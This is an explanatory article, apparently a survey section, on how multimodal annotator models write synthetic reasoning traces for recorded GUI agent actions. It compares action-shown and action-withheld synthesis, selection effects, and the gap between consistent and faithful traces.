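# Synthetic reasoning for recorded GUI actions: how multimodal models write it, how it is checked, and where it goes wrong

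## What do recorded GUI actions leave out, and why add reasoning to them?

A GUI agent is a model that operates software through its graphical user interface. It receives a screenshot and outputs a click, typed text or a scroll. Most current agents are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Developers train them largely by imitation. A program records the screen and the input while people carry out tasks on a computer or phone, and the model learns from these recordings to produce similar actions on similar screens.

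Such a recording contains the click but not the reason for it. Since about 2024, developers have used a strong multimodal model, the annotator model, to supply the missing reasons. It looks at each recorded step and writes a reasoning trace, a passage that describes the screen, the plan and the reason for the action. (Papers also call these traces thoughts, rationales or inner monologue.) A second model, the trained agent, then learns to write a trace before it acts. Whether the added text helps the agent act is easier to establish than whether it tells a reader why the agent acted.

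### One task, as recorded

Take a person working in 7-Zip, a program for compressing files, whose instruction is to open the General Information page of the help guide. The person presses F1, moves the mouse and clicks. In a form ready for training, the task comes to three steps:

| Step | Screenshot | Action label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 7-Zip window | hotkey("F1") |
| 2 | The help window, now open | click(x=0.1008, y=0.1847) |
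| 3 | The requested page | terminate("success") |

The coordinates are fractions of the screen's width and height, so the click landed about a tenth of the way across and a little under a fifth of the way down. An action label is the recorded action for one step, without the reason for it. A trajectory is the whole sequence of screenshots and actions. The people who prepare the data add the last label in a trajectory so that the agent also learns when to stop.

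*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that runs in the background on annotators' own computers and records screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree (a structured listing of the elements on screen). The raw recording of one task can contain thousands of low-level events. Fixed rules then merge consecutive key presses into one string of text, add up scroll movements in one direction, and combine each mouse movement with the click it leads to.

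Each remaining action needs a screenshot, but the frame at the moment of the click is a bad choice because the cursor is already on the target. In the 7-Zip task, the mouse had stopped less than one percent of the screen's height from the click point. A model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the cursor is. Wang and colleagues therefore search backward for a frame from before the mouse began to move. This problem is called leakage, which means that the training data contain information the agent will not have when it acts. A reasoning trace can also leak information if the annotator model had access to the recorded action or the next screenshot and used it in the text.

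Even carefully processed recordings leave out a good deal. The label for step 2 does not name what was under the cursor. The person could have opened the guide from the Help menu, and no field in the data records why they pressed F1 instead. If they had clicked a wrong entry and gone back, the mistake would appear in the trajectory like any other click. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, call this a semantic gap: raw recordings capture what the user did, but not why, or which visual element the user was after. Their own recordings are about as detailed as such data get, with continuous video at 30 frames per second for some 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, but they still had to generate the reasons with a model.

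People could write down their reasons while they work, but this is slow, and the best-known attempt at step-by-step description, AndroidControl, asked annotators for instructions instead. The dataset, presented in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), contains 15,283 demonstrations on Android phones. Before each action, annotators typed a short description, as if telling someone else to carry it out. Most descriptions are 3 to 14 words long. A typical one, "Set the hours to 6", names the next operation but doesn't explain why it is the right one. Collecting the data took 20 annotators about a year.

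### What the model learns from, with and without a trace

The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers start from a model that already handles images and text, give it the context of one step, and adjust its parameters so that the recorded action becomes more probable. The context $x$ consists of the instruction, the history of earlier steps and the current screenshot. With $a$ for the action, $D$ for the dataset and $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the action, the loss that training reduces is

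$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all recorded steps. A step adds nothing to the loss if the model gives the recorded action a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. The action is a string of tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, including those for the digits of the coordinates.

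This loss treats the recorded action as the only right one. At step 1, it penalises a model for favouring the Help menu, even though the menu would have worked equally well. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this problem partial verifiability in *GUI-Libra*. They describe it in reinforcement learning, where a mismatch with the label is only weak evidence that an action is invalid, though a match is good evidence that it is valid. Imitation learning has the same problem.

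With traces in the data, each step has a context $x$, a trace $c$ and an action $a$. The model learns to produce the trace and then the action as one continuous text, and the loss splits in two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)\big].$$

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the annotator model's trace. The second rewards it for producing the recorded action given the context and the trace. If the trace for step 2 ends with a decision to click the General Information entry, the first term already covers most of the choice of action. This leaves the second term to cover grounding, which means finding the screen coordinates of the element that an instruction or a trace refers to.

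The formula doesn't require the action to depend on the trace $c$. When the screenshot and history are enough to predict the click, a model can bring the second term close to zero while ignoring $c$, and separately reduce the first term by learning the annotator's style. The second term is also always computed with the annotator's trace during training, whereas in use the agent has to work from its own trace, including any mistakes in it.

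Length causes a more practical problem. Suppose a trace has 210 tokens and the action 40. The trace then supplies 84 percent of the tokens in the loss, though only the action touches the computer. Yang and colleagues respond with a weighted version, in which $g$ stands for the coordinate tokens, $a$ for the rest of the action and vertical bars for the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \alpha_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,c) + \alpha_g \log \pi_\theta(g \mid x,c,a)}{|c| + \alpha_a|a| + \alpha_g|g|}.$$

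Setting both weights, $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_g$, to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning. With both at 5, the 40 action tokens in the example have a total weight of 200, nearly equal to that of the trace. The training mix also includes samples without a trace, for which $c$ is empty and the first term is zero.

One reason to add reasoning to recorded actions is to improve performance. Wang and colleagues got poor results from actions alone, even with tens of thousands of trajectories. The other reasons are older than GUI training data.

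### From ReAct to "System 2"

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the pattern of thought and action that GUI developers later adopted. Their method lets a language model choose between acting on its environment and writing a thought in ordinary language. The thought doesn't change the environment, but it is added to the context and can inform the next choice. They argue that working out the right action from the context can take a lot of computation, and that a written thought can hold intermediate results such as a subgoal, a relevant detail from the last observation or a note on progress. In the main experiments, they prompted a large model, PaLM-540B, without further training, using a few worked examples in which people had written their thoughts alongside their actions. The method beat imitation and reinforcement learning baselines by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld,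 a text game about household tasks, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Yao and colleagues also said that people could inspect the traces to understand the basis of the model's decisions. Their own hand check gives some reason for caution. Among 50 correct answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, 6 percent came with invented facts or reasoning. The share was 14 percent for a model that reasoned without taking actions.

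*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) also challenges the claim that written reasoning improves performance. After experiments that varied the prompts, it attributes ReAct's success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problem, not to interleaving thoughts with actions. These experiments tested only prompting, and a model trained on many thousands of traces may behave differently. Still, ReAct's scores are weak evidence that the written reasoning explains the success.

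*UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye et al., 2025) credits ReAct as the inspiration for its format, which puts a thought between each screenshot and the action that follows. In ReAct's worked examples, the person who acted also wrote the thought, whereas in GUI training data a person acts and an annotator model adds the thought afterwards. The model may see the recorded action and write a reason for it (action-shown synthesis), or it may reason and choose an action without seeing the recorded one, in which case developers keep the traces that reach the recorded action (action-withheld synthesis).

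GUI papers often call the two output formats System 1 and System 2. Qin and colleagues use System 1 for fast, automatic responses, such as clicking a familiar button, and System 2 for deliberate thinking, which their agent does by generating explicit thoughts before each action. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models generally. The terms come from psychology, and *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) links their popularity in AI to Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The same survey cautions against humanising the models, which predict one token after another in both cases; longer answers may help only because each small step makes the correct answer more probable.

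System 1 means that the model outputs an action directly, and System 2 means that it writes out its deliberation first. The labels don't imply two mechanisms inside the model, and their usage is too loose to offer much support for that idea. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, Reasoning, Refinement*, use System 1 for a program that parses the screen into elements and System 2 for a grounding agent trained with reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) counts any language model that generates its answer token by token as System 2, which would include an agent that outputs only a click.

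### How much reasoning the datasets hold

Yang and colleagues counted the average number of thought tokens per step in open datasets for the web and for phones:

| Dataset | Thought tokens per step | Steps | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Mind2Web | 0 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| GUIAct | 0 | 17,000 | 2,500 |
| AMEX | 0 | 35,000 | 3,000 |
| ScaleCUA | 0 | 170,000 | 19,000 |
| AndroidControl | 11 | 75,000 | 14,000 |
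| GUI-Net-1M | 37 | 4 million | 1 million |
| AGUVIS, shorter version | 56 | 300,000 | 35,000 |
| AGUVIS, longer version | 85 | 300,000 | 35,000 |
| GUI-Libra-81K | 210 | 81,000 | 9,000 |

Four of the datasets have no reasoning. AndroidControl's 11 tokens are probably the typed instructions that Li and colleagues collected, in which case it has none either. AGUVIS pools existing public recordings and adds short model-written thoughts. GUI-Libra-81K draws on much the same sources but uses a more detailed prompt for observation, reflection and planning. It stands out for the length of its reasoning per step, but GUI-Net-1M has far more in total, with roughly 150 million thought tokens against 17 million.

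The count does not include desktop data, where the traces are longer. The synthetic annotations of Nayak and colleagues average 497 words per step, but only 194 of those are reasoning about what to do. The rest describe the screen, name the action or reflect on the outcome. Comparisons of length therefore depend on which of these parts are counted, and a high figure may mostly reflect a thorough description of the screen.

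### Consistency and faithfulness

A reasoning trace's consistency is easy to confuse with its faithfulness. The trace is consistent if it implies the action that accompanies it, and faithful if it states what actually determined that action.

Suppose a trained agent working on the 7-Zip task has just pressed F1. It writes that the list on the left contains an entry for General Information and that the next step is to click this entry. Then it clicks the entry, at (0.10, 0.18). In seven recordings of similar tasks that such an agent might have learned from, people were looking for seven different help pages, but their first click after F1 always fell inside the same small patch, about 5 percent of the screen's width and less than 3 percent of its height. The agent could have learned to click there after F1, and learned separately that a sentence about a list usually comes before such a click.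 Its training loss would be low for both the text and the click. The sentence would be true of the screen and would match the click, even though the agent hadn't used the list to choose where to click.

Qin and colleagues see the same risk in the training data, where an annotator model that knows the action in advance can write a thought that seems to fit the action but has no causal link to it. Nobody can tell how the person in the recording chose where to click, because no one noted what the person was thinking. A trained agent can be tested by moving the help window to the other side of the screen and running the step again. An agent that finds the entry by reading the list will click the entry's new position, while one that relies on the habit will click the old spot, quite possibly after writing the same sentence as before.

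## How does a model write a reason for an action it has been shown?

For step 2 of the 7-Zip task, action-shown synthesis would give the annotator model the instruction, the screenshot of the help window and the label click(x=0.1008, y=0.1847). The model has to work out what is at that point and then explain why someone would click there, writing as if the click had not happened yet.

The annotator model therefore samples a trace $c$ with more information than the trained agent will have:

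$$c \sim q(c \mid x, a, e).$$

Here $x$ is the context, $a$ is the recorded action, and $e$ is any further evidence, such as the next screenshot or a transcript of what the person said. The trained agent learns to write the trace $c$ from $x$ alone. Suppose that on one screen two thirds of the people recorded press F1 and the rest open the Help menu. About two thirds of the traces for that screen will then contain reasons for pressing F1, and the agent will learn to write such reasons about as often. The agent has usually chosen an action by the end of its trace, but the annotator model never has to choose because it is shown the recorded action.

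### From ActRe to AGUVIS

In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then picks an action. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) reversed the order to make training data. Its ActRe agent is a prompted language model that is given an action, even an arbitrary one, and writes a reason for it. Placing the reason before the action makes the step look as if the reasoning came first. The method worked in text environments and let agents collect trajectories with actions that their own reasoning would not have led to.

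*Android in the Zoo* (2024) added written thoughts to phone screenshots, in a format it calls chain-of-action-thought. Wang and colleagues count 1,987 tasks in the dataset. People carried out all of them, in about six steps each, and the steps come with a short inner monologue.

Most of the recordings AGUVIS drew on lacked written reasoning, so its developers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, add it. They gave the model the task instruction, the past actions and the current action, and it wrote reasoning connecting the past actions to the current one. Wang and colleagues borrowed AGUVIS's way of dividing the text into levels and recording earlier steps, and they describe their OpenCUA pipeline as an extension of AGUVIS and ActRe.

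### One click in two prompts

A training example that Wang and colleagues published shows what the extension adds. The task is to open a Google Docs document called "Destination Columns-A", look up the first word of its second paragraph on Wikipedia, and attach the description to that word as a footnote. In the first four steps, the person copies the word, "Travelers", and switches to a browser tab that still shows an old Google search for "gpt". The fifth recorded action is a click at (0.157, 0.1229).

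An AGUVIS-style prompt for this step might contain the following. The wording is an illustration, not the original prompt.

> Task: Look up the first word of the second paragraph of "Destination Columns-A" on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote.
>
> Past actions: opened the document; selected "Travelers"; pressed Ctrl+C; clicked the Google search tab.
>
> Current action: click(x=0.157, y=0.1229)
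>
> Image: the current screenshot.
>
> Describe what matters on the screen, explain why this action comes next, and state the action in one sentence.

GPT-4o might answer (this example is also invented) that the browser shows a Google search page, that finding the word's meaning requires a new search, and that the next step is to click the search box.

That is a sensible reason, but to write it the model had to guess which element was clicked and, from the screenshot alone, whether the previous click had worked. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the label refers to a point 301 pixels across and 133 down, and the model has to work out which element is there. Vision-language models are often poor at relating elements to coordinates. When Wang and colleagues tested the reverse task, finding the point that matches a description, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B found 39.4 percent of the targets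 in ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software. If GPT-4o took the click to be on a link below the search box, nothing in the prompt would correct it, and it could write an equally fluent reason for clicking the link.

OpenCUA's generator, the component that writes the traces, gets help with both. It runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Wang and colleagues draw a red marker on the screenshot at the click point and add an enlarged patch of the image, an idea they take from V*, a system for visual search. They also pass on text about earlier steps. For the same click, an OpenCUA-style prompt might contain the following, once more as an illustration:

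> Task and past actions: as above.
>
> Reflection on the last step: The click opened the Google tab, which shows a search for "gpt".
>
> Current action: pyautogui.click(x=0.157, y=0.1229)
>
> Images: the screenshot with a red marker at the click point; an enlarged view of the area around it.
>
> Write an observation, a thought and an action.

The reflector, another component built on Claude, writes the reflection. It compares the screenshots before and after each action and excludes faulty steps from training. A third component, the summarizer, rewrites vague task instructions to match what the person did.

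The marker and the patch matter for actions with coordinates, which are the majority. Clicks alone make up 57 to 64 percent of recorded actions, depending on the operating system. For hotkey("F1"), the label already includes the key, so the model only has to supply the purpose. Wang and colleagues' recording tool can often look up a clicked element's text in the accessibility tree, and annotators see it when they review a recording. The generator's listed inputs do not include this text, so Claude has to read the element's name from the image.

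### What the generator writes

The published thought for the click on the search box is about 300 words long. It starts with a statement that the switch to the Google page succeeded, which probably comes from the reflection on step 4. Next come the observation that the box contains "gpt" instead of "Travelers", a list of the remaining work, and a progress review in six numbered points, four of them ticked off. The thought then gives reasons for clicking the box and a prediction that the text cursor will appear there.

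Wang and colleagues instruct the trained agent to write its thought in the first person, following a fixed outline. The agent should assess progress, check for errors, list possible next actions, choose one and predict its consequences. Before typing, it should also note where the text cursor is and what the field should contain afterwards.

The weakest part of this example is the reason for choosing the click over other actions. Claude calls the click "the most efficient next action" because it requires no additional steps, one sentence after explaining that the old query must be selected, deleted and replaced. Pressing Ctrl+L to select the address bar and typing the new query there would have avoided the deletion. A person comparing the two options might have noticed this, but Claude didn't have to choose between them because it was shown the click and asked to justify it.

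The action sentence comes after the thought and before the code. Here it is an instruction to click the Google search box that shows "gpt". It should identify the target without coordinates, using its name if it has one and otherwise its shape, colour or position.

### From text to training example

Wang and colleagues combine the three kinds of text into outputs of different lengths:

| Level | What the agent learns to write |
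|---|---|
| L1 | Action sentence, code |
| L2 | Thought, action sentence, code |
| L3 | Observation, thought, action sentence, code |

They train on a mixture of all three. The action sentence is most directly connected to the code, and the thought contains the planning that leads to that sentence. The observation adds information about the screen but also describes elements irrelevant to the task. When the agent operates a computer, they have it write at level L2.

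Even the shortest output, L1, contains synthetic text. At L1 the agent gives no reason for its action, but it does learn to name its target before clicking, and the annotator model wrote that name. Comparing L1 with L2 therefore shows what the thought adds to a description of the action, rather than what text adds to a bare label.

The example's input is more compact. It begins with the general instructions and the action sentences for steps 1 and 2, without their screenshots. Steps 3 and 4 each have a screenshot and an action sentence. The current screenshot and the task instruction come last. The agent learns to produce the output for step 5, and the loss is computed only on that output.

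The context leaves out thoughts from earlier steps because they would take up too much room. The agent cannot look back at its earlier reasoning, so each thought includes a long progress report that restates whatever it needs from before. The omission also means that the short action sentences serve as context for later steps. The agent learns to imitate Claude's sentence for step 4 at that step, then sees it as part of the context at step 5. If Claude misnames a button, the error enters the training data in both places unless the reflector catches it.

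Synthetic reasoning costs about $0.60 per task, or roughly three cents a step at an average of 18.6 steps. Recording some 22,000 tasks cost about $20,000, or 90 cents each, and Wang and colleagues put the total for the dataset at about $32,000. The reasoning therefore accounts for more than a third of the budget. It is still cheap compared with paying people to write 300 words for every step, which would mean more than 400,000 passages.

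### The same pipeline with a newer model

Nayak and colleagues applied OpenCUA's pipeline to the desktop recordings in CUA-Suite, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the annotator model. The 497 words per step fall into four layers:

| Layer | Average words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 157 | 32% |
| Thought | 194 | 39% |
| Action description | 18 | 4% |
| Reflection | 127 | 26% |

The reflection analyses the outcome of the action, so it depends on the next screenshot and an agent could not write it before acting. It can serve as context for the following step, as it does in OpenCUA, or help teach an agent to notice its own mistakes. Nayak and colleagues store each step with both screenshots and all four layers, so later developers can train a model to predict the code from the screenshot and the action description, which mainly tests grounding, or to produce the thought from the screenshot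 and the task.

Their release includes the code for generating this text but not the text itself. They tested existing OpenCUA models on their recordings and did not train a new agent on the traces. The 497-word figure therefore measures only how much Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes under this pipeline. It is still unknown whether its reasons are better than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Reasons for actions in tutorial videos

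Public tutorial videos are far more plentiful than recordings made for training, but they have no log of clicks and key presses, so a pipeline must first recover the actions from the images. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for 39,000 YouTube videos and obtained 1.52 million steps. They trained one model to detect when an action occurs and another to infer its details, such as the click point or the typed text. Both models were trained on OpenCUA recordings, whose logs supply the right answers.

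GPT-5 then writes the reason. It receives the inferred action, a frame from before it, usually one from after it, and a transcript of the speech from a minute before the action to a minute after it. A red circle may mark the click point. The inputs include no task instruction or earlier actions, because a tutorial video comes with neither, so GPT-5 has to infer the person's goal from the speech and images.

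The speech is the closest thing in these pipelines to a recorded reason. If a presenter says that the header row should stay visible and then clicks Freeze Panes, the transcript contains the purpose of the click. Matching speech to action is harder when actions come quickly. The collected videos average about 11 minutes. If the processed ones are typical, their roughly 39 steps come at three to four a minute, and the transcript for one click covers around seven actions. Presenters also digress and describe things they did earlier. Lu and colleagues have GPT-5 treat speech as a weak hint about the reason and rely on the images where the two conflict.

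They instruct GPT-5 to write a thought of four to eight sentences in the first person, as if the presenter were thinking. It should cover the aim, the spoken context, what changes between the two frames, the purpose of each part of the action, and what to check or do next. GPT-5 must not mention the frames, the transcript or the red circle, and it should avoid hedging. As a result, a reader of the finished trace can't tell which purposes the presenter stated and which GPT-5 guessed. Describing what changed on the screen also leaks the action's result into the thought, which the trained agent has to write before anything changes.

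The action may also be wrong. Reviewers checked 500 inferred actions against the frames before and after them. The inferred details would plausibly have produced the change on the screen in 66 percent of cases overall, 71 percent for clicks and 37 percent for drags. GPT-5 has to explain every action it receives, and its required output format has no field for reporting that an action looks mistaken. Many steps may therefore combine a wrong action with a confident reason for taking it. OpenCUA avoids most of this problem because its actions come from an input log.

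### When the model infers the action as well

The most recent of these pipelines, described in *T2T Technical Report* (Xie, Fei and colleagues, November 2026), gives both jobs to one model, GPT-5.5. It processes a whole video in one call, or one long stretch at a time if the video exceeds the model's input limit. It receives low-resolution frames about one second apart, pairs of sharper frames from around each detected change on the screen, and the transcript. It then divides the video into tasks, writes an instruction for each, lists the actions, and adds a thought of one or two sentences to every action.

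GPT-5.5 therefore has far more information about the task, including how it ends, than GPT-5 has in VideoAgentTrek, where each request covers a single action. It can connect a click to something that happened ten minutes earlier.

GPT-5.5 is given no recorded action label, but it has the frames that follow and works out from them what the person did. This therefore falls between action-shown and action-withheld synthesis. In the list of fields GPT-5.5 must fill in, the thought comes after the action and its target, so if it writes them in that order, it is explaining an action it has just named.

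OpenCUA starts with a logged click point, and Claude names the element there. T2T reverses this order. GPT-5.5 names the element first, and a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, then searches for it in the screenshot to get the coordinates. Xie and colleagues therefore give GPT-5.5 long instructions on naming targets and a single line on the reason. The name must refer to the smallest control that produces the change, use its visible label, and not mention the element's purpose or the task's goal.

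The two procedures lead to different errors. When Claude misnames the element under a logged click, the text doesn't match the coordinates, and comparing them could reveal the mistake. When GPT-5.5 names the wrong control, Qwen3.7-Plus may well find that control and return its position. The text and coordinates then match, but the trace explains a click that nobody made. Xie and colleagues discard a click if the grounding model cannot find its target, but this catches only names that match nothing on the screen.

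T2T also shows why the red marker must be kept out of the agent's training images. Presenters often add coloured boxes and arrows to show what they are clicking. Xie and colleagues reject a video if at least a quarter of the sampled frames contain a coloured box outline, or if annotation colours cover more than 15 percent of the frame area on average. An agent trained on such images could learn to follow the boxes and would fail on an ordinary screen. The marks that OpenCUA and VideoAgentTrek add for the annotator model would have the same effect if they were left in.

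The T2T corpus includes about 658,000 planning samples, in which reasoning precedes the action. Xie and colleagues did not use these samples to train the agent they tested. They trained it on about 346,000 samples that cover only choosing the next action and locating elements, so the agent's scores are not evidence for or against GPT-5.5's reasons.

Newer annotator models have not led to steadily longer reasons. The requested length has ranged from one or two sentences with GPT-5.5 to several paragraphs with the Claude models, depending on what the developers wanted the text for. The larger differences lie in the evidence that the model receives:

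| Pipeline | Annotator model | Source of the action | Images | Other evidence | Text per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGUVIS | GPT-4o | Recording | Current screenshot | Instruction, past actions | Short description and thought |
| OpenCUA, by Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Input log | Screenshots, red marker, enlarged patch | Task goal, past actions, earlier reflections | Observation, thought and action |
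| CUA-Suite, by Nayak and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Input log | As in OpenCUA's pipeline | As in OpenCUA's pipeline | Four layers, about 497 words |
| VideoAgentTrek, by Lu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Inferred by two trained models | Frames before and after, sometimes with a red circle | Speech from a minute before to a minute after | Action description and thought of 4 to 8 sentences |
| T2T, by Xie and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Inferred by GPT-5.5 itself | Frames from the whole video or a long stretch of it | Transcript, summaries of earlier stretches | Action description and thought of 1 or 2 sentences |

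## Can the reason be written before the model sees the action?

Qin and colleagues first synthesized thoughts for UI-TARS by showing the model the recorded action, but they did not want to rely on this method because a model that knows the action may shape the thought to fit it. The thought may then omit the considerations that would lead someone to choose that action. Claude's remark that clicking the Google search box was the most efficient next action is a mild example.

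Their remedy, which they call thought bootstrapping, is to hide the label of the current step. For step 2 of the 7-Zip task, the model would get the instruction, the earlier steps and the screenshot of the help window, but not click(x=0.1008, y=0.1847). It writes a thought and chooses an action, and repeats this several times. One sample might decide to scroll down the list, another to type into a search field, and another to click the General Information entry. Only the click on the entry matches the recording, so only that thought enters the training data. In symbols, the developers draw

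$$(\hat c_i, \hat a_i) \sim \pi_{\text{early}}(c, a \mid x), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k,$$

and keep a thought $\hat c_i$ whose action $\hat a_i$ equals the recorded action $a$. The model $\pi_{\text{early}}$ is an early checkpoint of UI-TARS, so the agent writes thoughts for its own later training. Qin and colleagues call the number of samples "max-try" and give no value for it. If the checkpoint had already trained on the action-shown thoughts, as the order of the two stages suggests, it may also have picked up their habits.

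The idea goes back to *STaR* (2022), in which Zelikman and colleagues had a language model improve its reasoning on questions with known answers. The model first writes a rationale and an answer without being shown the solution, and the researchers keep the rationales that end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for a rationale that leads to it. They then fine-tune the model on both kinds of rationale, leaving out the hints as if the model had found every answer unaided, and repeat the process.

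### What the selection does

Developers who withhold the label still use it to choose among the finished thoughts. Suppose the model writes a thought $c$ with probability $\pi(c \mid x)$ and then takes the recorded action with probability $\pi(a \mid x, c)$. If the developers keep the first sample that matches, the probability that the kept thought is $c$ is

$$P(c \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{\pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c)}{p}, \qquad p = \sum_{c'} \pi(c' \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, c'),$$

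where $p$ is the overall chance that one sample reaches the label. Thoughts that make the recorded action more probable therefore have a better chance of surviving. Action-shown synthesis has no such test, because the annotator model never has to get from its thought to an action.

The test works only if the model uses its thoughts. If a model clicks the same spot whatever it has written, $\pi(a \mid x, c) = p$ for every thought, so $p$ cancels and the kept thoughts are a random sample of what the model tends to write. This would happen with an agent that had learned to click near the top left of the 7-Zip help window after pressing F1. Qin and colleagues say that selecting the matching thought ensures a causal link between the reasoning and the action, which is too strong. Their procedure guarantees only that the thought came first and that the label did not shape its wording. They also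 say the procedure produces better annotations, but report no experiment comparing agents trained on the two kinds of thought.

### How many steps survive

Withholding the label has a cost that action-shown synthesis avoids, since a model that must find the action for itself will sometimes fail. If one sample reaches the label with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, all $k$ of them miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. The step therefore survives with probability $1-(1-p)^k$:

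| Chance that one sample matches | 1 sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With eight samples, a step that the model gets right six times in ten is almost certain to be kept, while one that it gets right once in ten has a 57 percent chance. The hardest steps in the table need many more samples. A step with $p = 0.01$ needs 299 to have a 95 percent chance of being kept.

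Benchmark results from Yang and colleagues show that real steps are spread unevenly over this range. They tested models on 398 steps from AndroidControl after correcting the labels, and counted how often one attempt matched and how often at least one of four did. Given only the overall goal, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched on 56.5 percent of steps with one attempt and 72.9 percent with four. If every step had been equally hard, with $p = 0.565$, four attempts would have reached 96 percent. The model evidently matches some steps easily but almost never matches others, where resampling helps little. On their corrected version of the web dataset MM-Mind2Web, the same model went from 48.0 percent with one attempt to 57.6 percent with four, leaving more than two fifths of the steps without a match.

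Not all of these misses are failures of reasoning. A sample that opens the Help menu instead of pressing F1 counts as a miss, although it would have worked. In uncorrected data, the label itself may be wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate the error rate in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates at roughly 20 percent, and discarding those steps helps. But the filter cannot distinguish a bad label from an unusual but valid choice or a hard decision. The pipeline in *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), which trains an agent called GUI-Owl, addresses part of this problem by having people check the recorded action when models struggle to reproduce it.

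Losing the hard decisions matters because they are where an agent would gain most from an example of good reasoning. An agent can still learn the action from a step without a matching thought, and Qin and colleagues keep recordings without thoughts in their training mix. But the agent then sees reasoning mostly on steps that an earlier version of it could already handle.

### Right clicks for bad reasons

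A matching action is also weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. The model may misread the screen, or forget what it has already done, and still click the right button. This is more likely when the action is easy to guess. A random click would rarely land on a small icon, but scrolling has only four directions, and many screens have one prominent button.

Resampling makes the problem worse by raising the share of kept thoughts that are faulty. Suppose that on every step 5 percent of all samples reach the label through faulty reasoning. Then one in twelve kept thoughts is faulty on a step with $p = 0.6$, and one in two on a step with $p = 0.1$. If a dataset contains equal numbers of these two kinds of step, 14 percent of the kept thoughts are faulty with one sample per step. With eight samples per step the share rises to 23 percent, because most of the additional steps that get a kept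 thought are hard ones. The 5 percent is an assumption, but the share rises whenever faulty reasoning accounts for a larger share of the successes on hard steps than on easy ones.

*Mobile-Agent-v3* adds a test that reasoning is less likely to pass by luck. The pipeline predicts an action from the reasoning alone, without the context in which the model wrote it, and checks the prediction against the label. Rambling that happens to precede the right click should fail because it doesn't indicate what to click, but a thought that ends by naming the right button will pass even if the reasons before it are poor. The test therefore measures whether the text is enough to identify the action, which is closer to consistency than to faithfulness.

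### Hints in place of the answer

STaR handles hard questions by revealing the answer, which brings back the problem that Qin and colleagues describe. In *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reveal less. They trained an agent with 3 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the teacher. In a warm-up stage, the teacher worked through recorded steps without the label, using the same prompt that the agent would receive in use. They kept the traces that led to correct actions and fine-tuned the agent on 58,000 of them, along with other data.

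They then run the agent on the recordings and collect its mistakes. For each mistake, the teacher sees the recorded action beside the agent's wrong action and thought, works out what went wrong, and writes up to three short guidelines. The teacher's prompt forbids it from including content from the correct answer. For the 7-Zip step, a suitable guideline might be to read the names in the list before clicking. Mentioning that the entry is at the top of the list would reveal almost as much as the label, and the method doesn't check for this.

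The agent, rather than the teacher, writes the new thought. In a first round of reinforcement learning, it sees its old mistake and the guidelines, samples several responses and earns a reward for those whose action matches. A second round removes the mistake and the guidelines, which the agent will not have on a new task, so it has to reach the action through a thought it wrote without them. This improves on STaR, which deletes the hint from the training text but keeps a rationale that the model wrote with the answer in view.

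The reward gives credit for loose matches. A click can land a tenth of the screen's height from the recorded point, or 108 pixels on a screen 1080 pixels high, and still earn half the maximum reward for a click. In a list of help topics, that could be several entries away from the right one. Closer clicks earn more, which makes this less of a problem, but a thought about the wrong entry can still receive partial credit.

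The agent did better on two benchmarks of recorded tasks than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. That version had no hints, but it also had no reward for mentioning earlier steps in the thought, and it did not train on grounding tasks alongside the recorded steps. Any of these differences could explain part of the gain, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the hints.

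### A teacher that knows more than the student

Another way to save hard steps is to have a stronger model attempt them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiGUI-R1*, look for steps that their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gets wrong when given only the overall goal but right when also given the step's sub-goal. They take this to mean that the model can operate the screen but cannot work out what to do next. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the same model matched 36.4 percent of actions when given the goal and 71.1 percent when given an instruction for the step, which suggests that at least a third of the steps would qualify.

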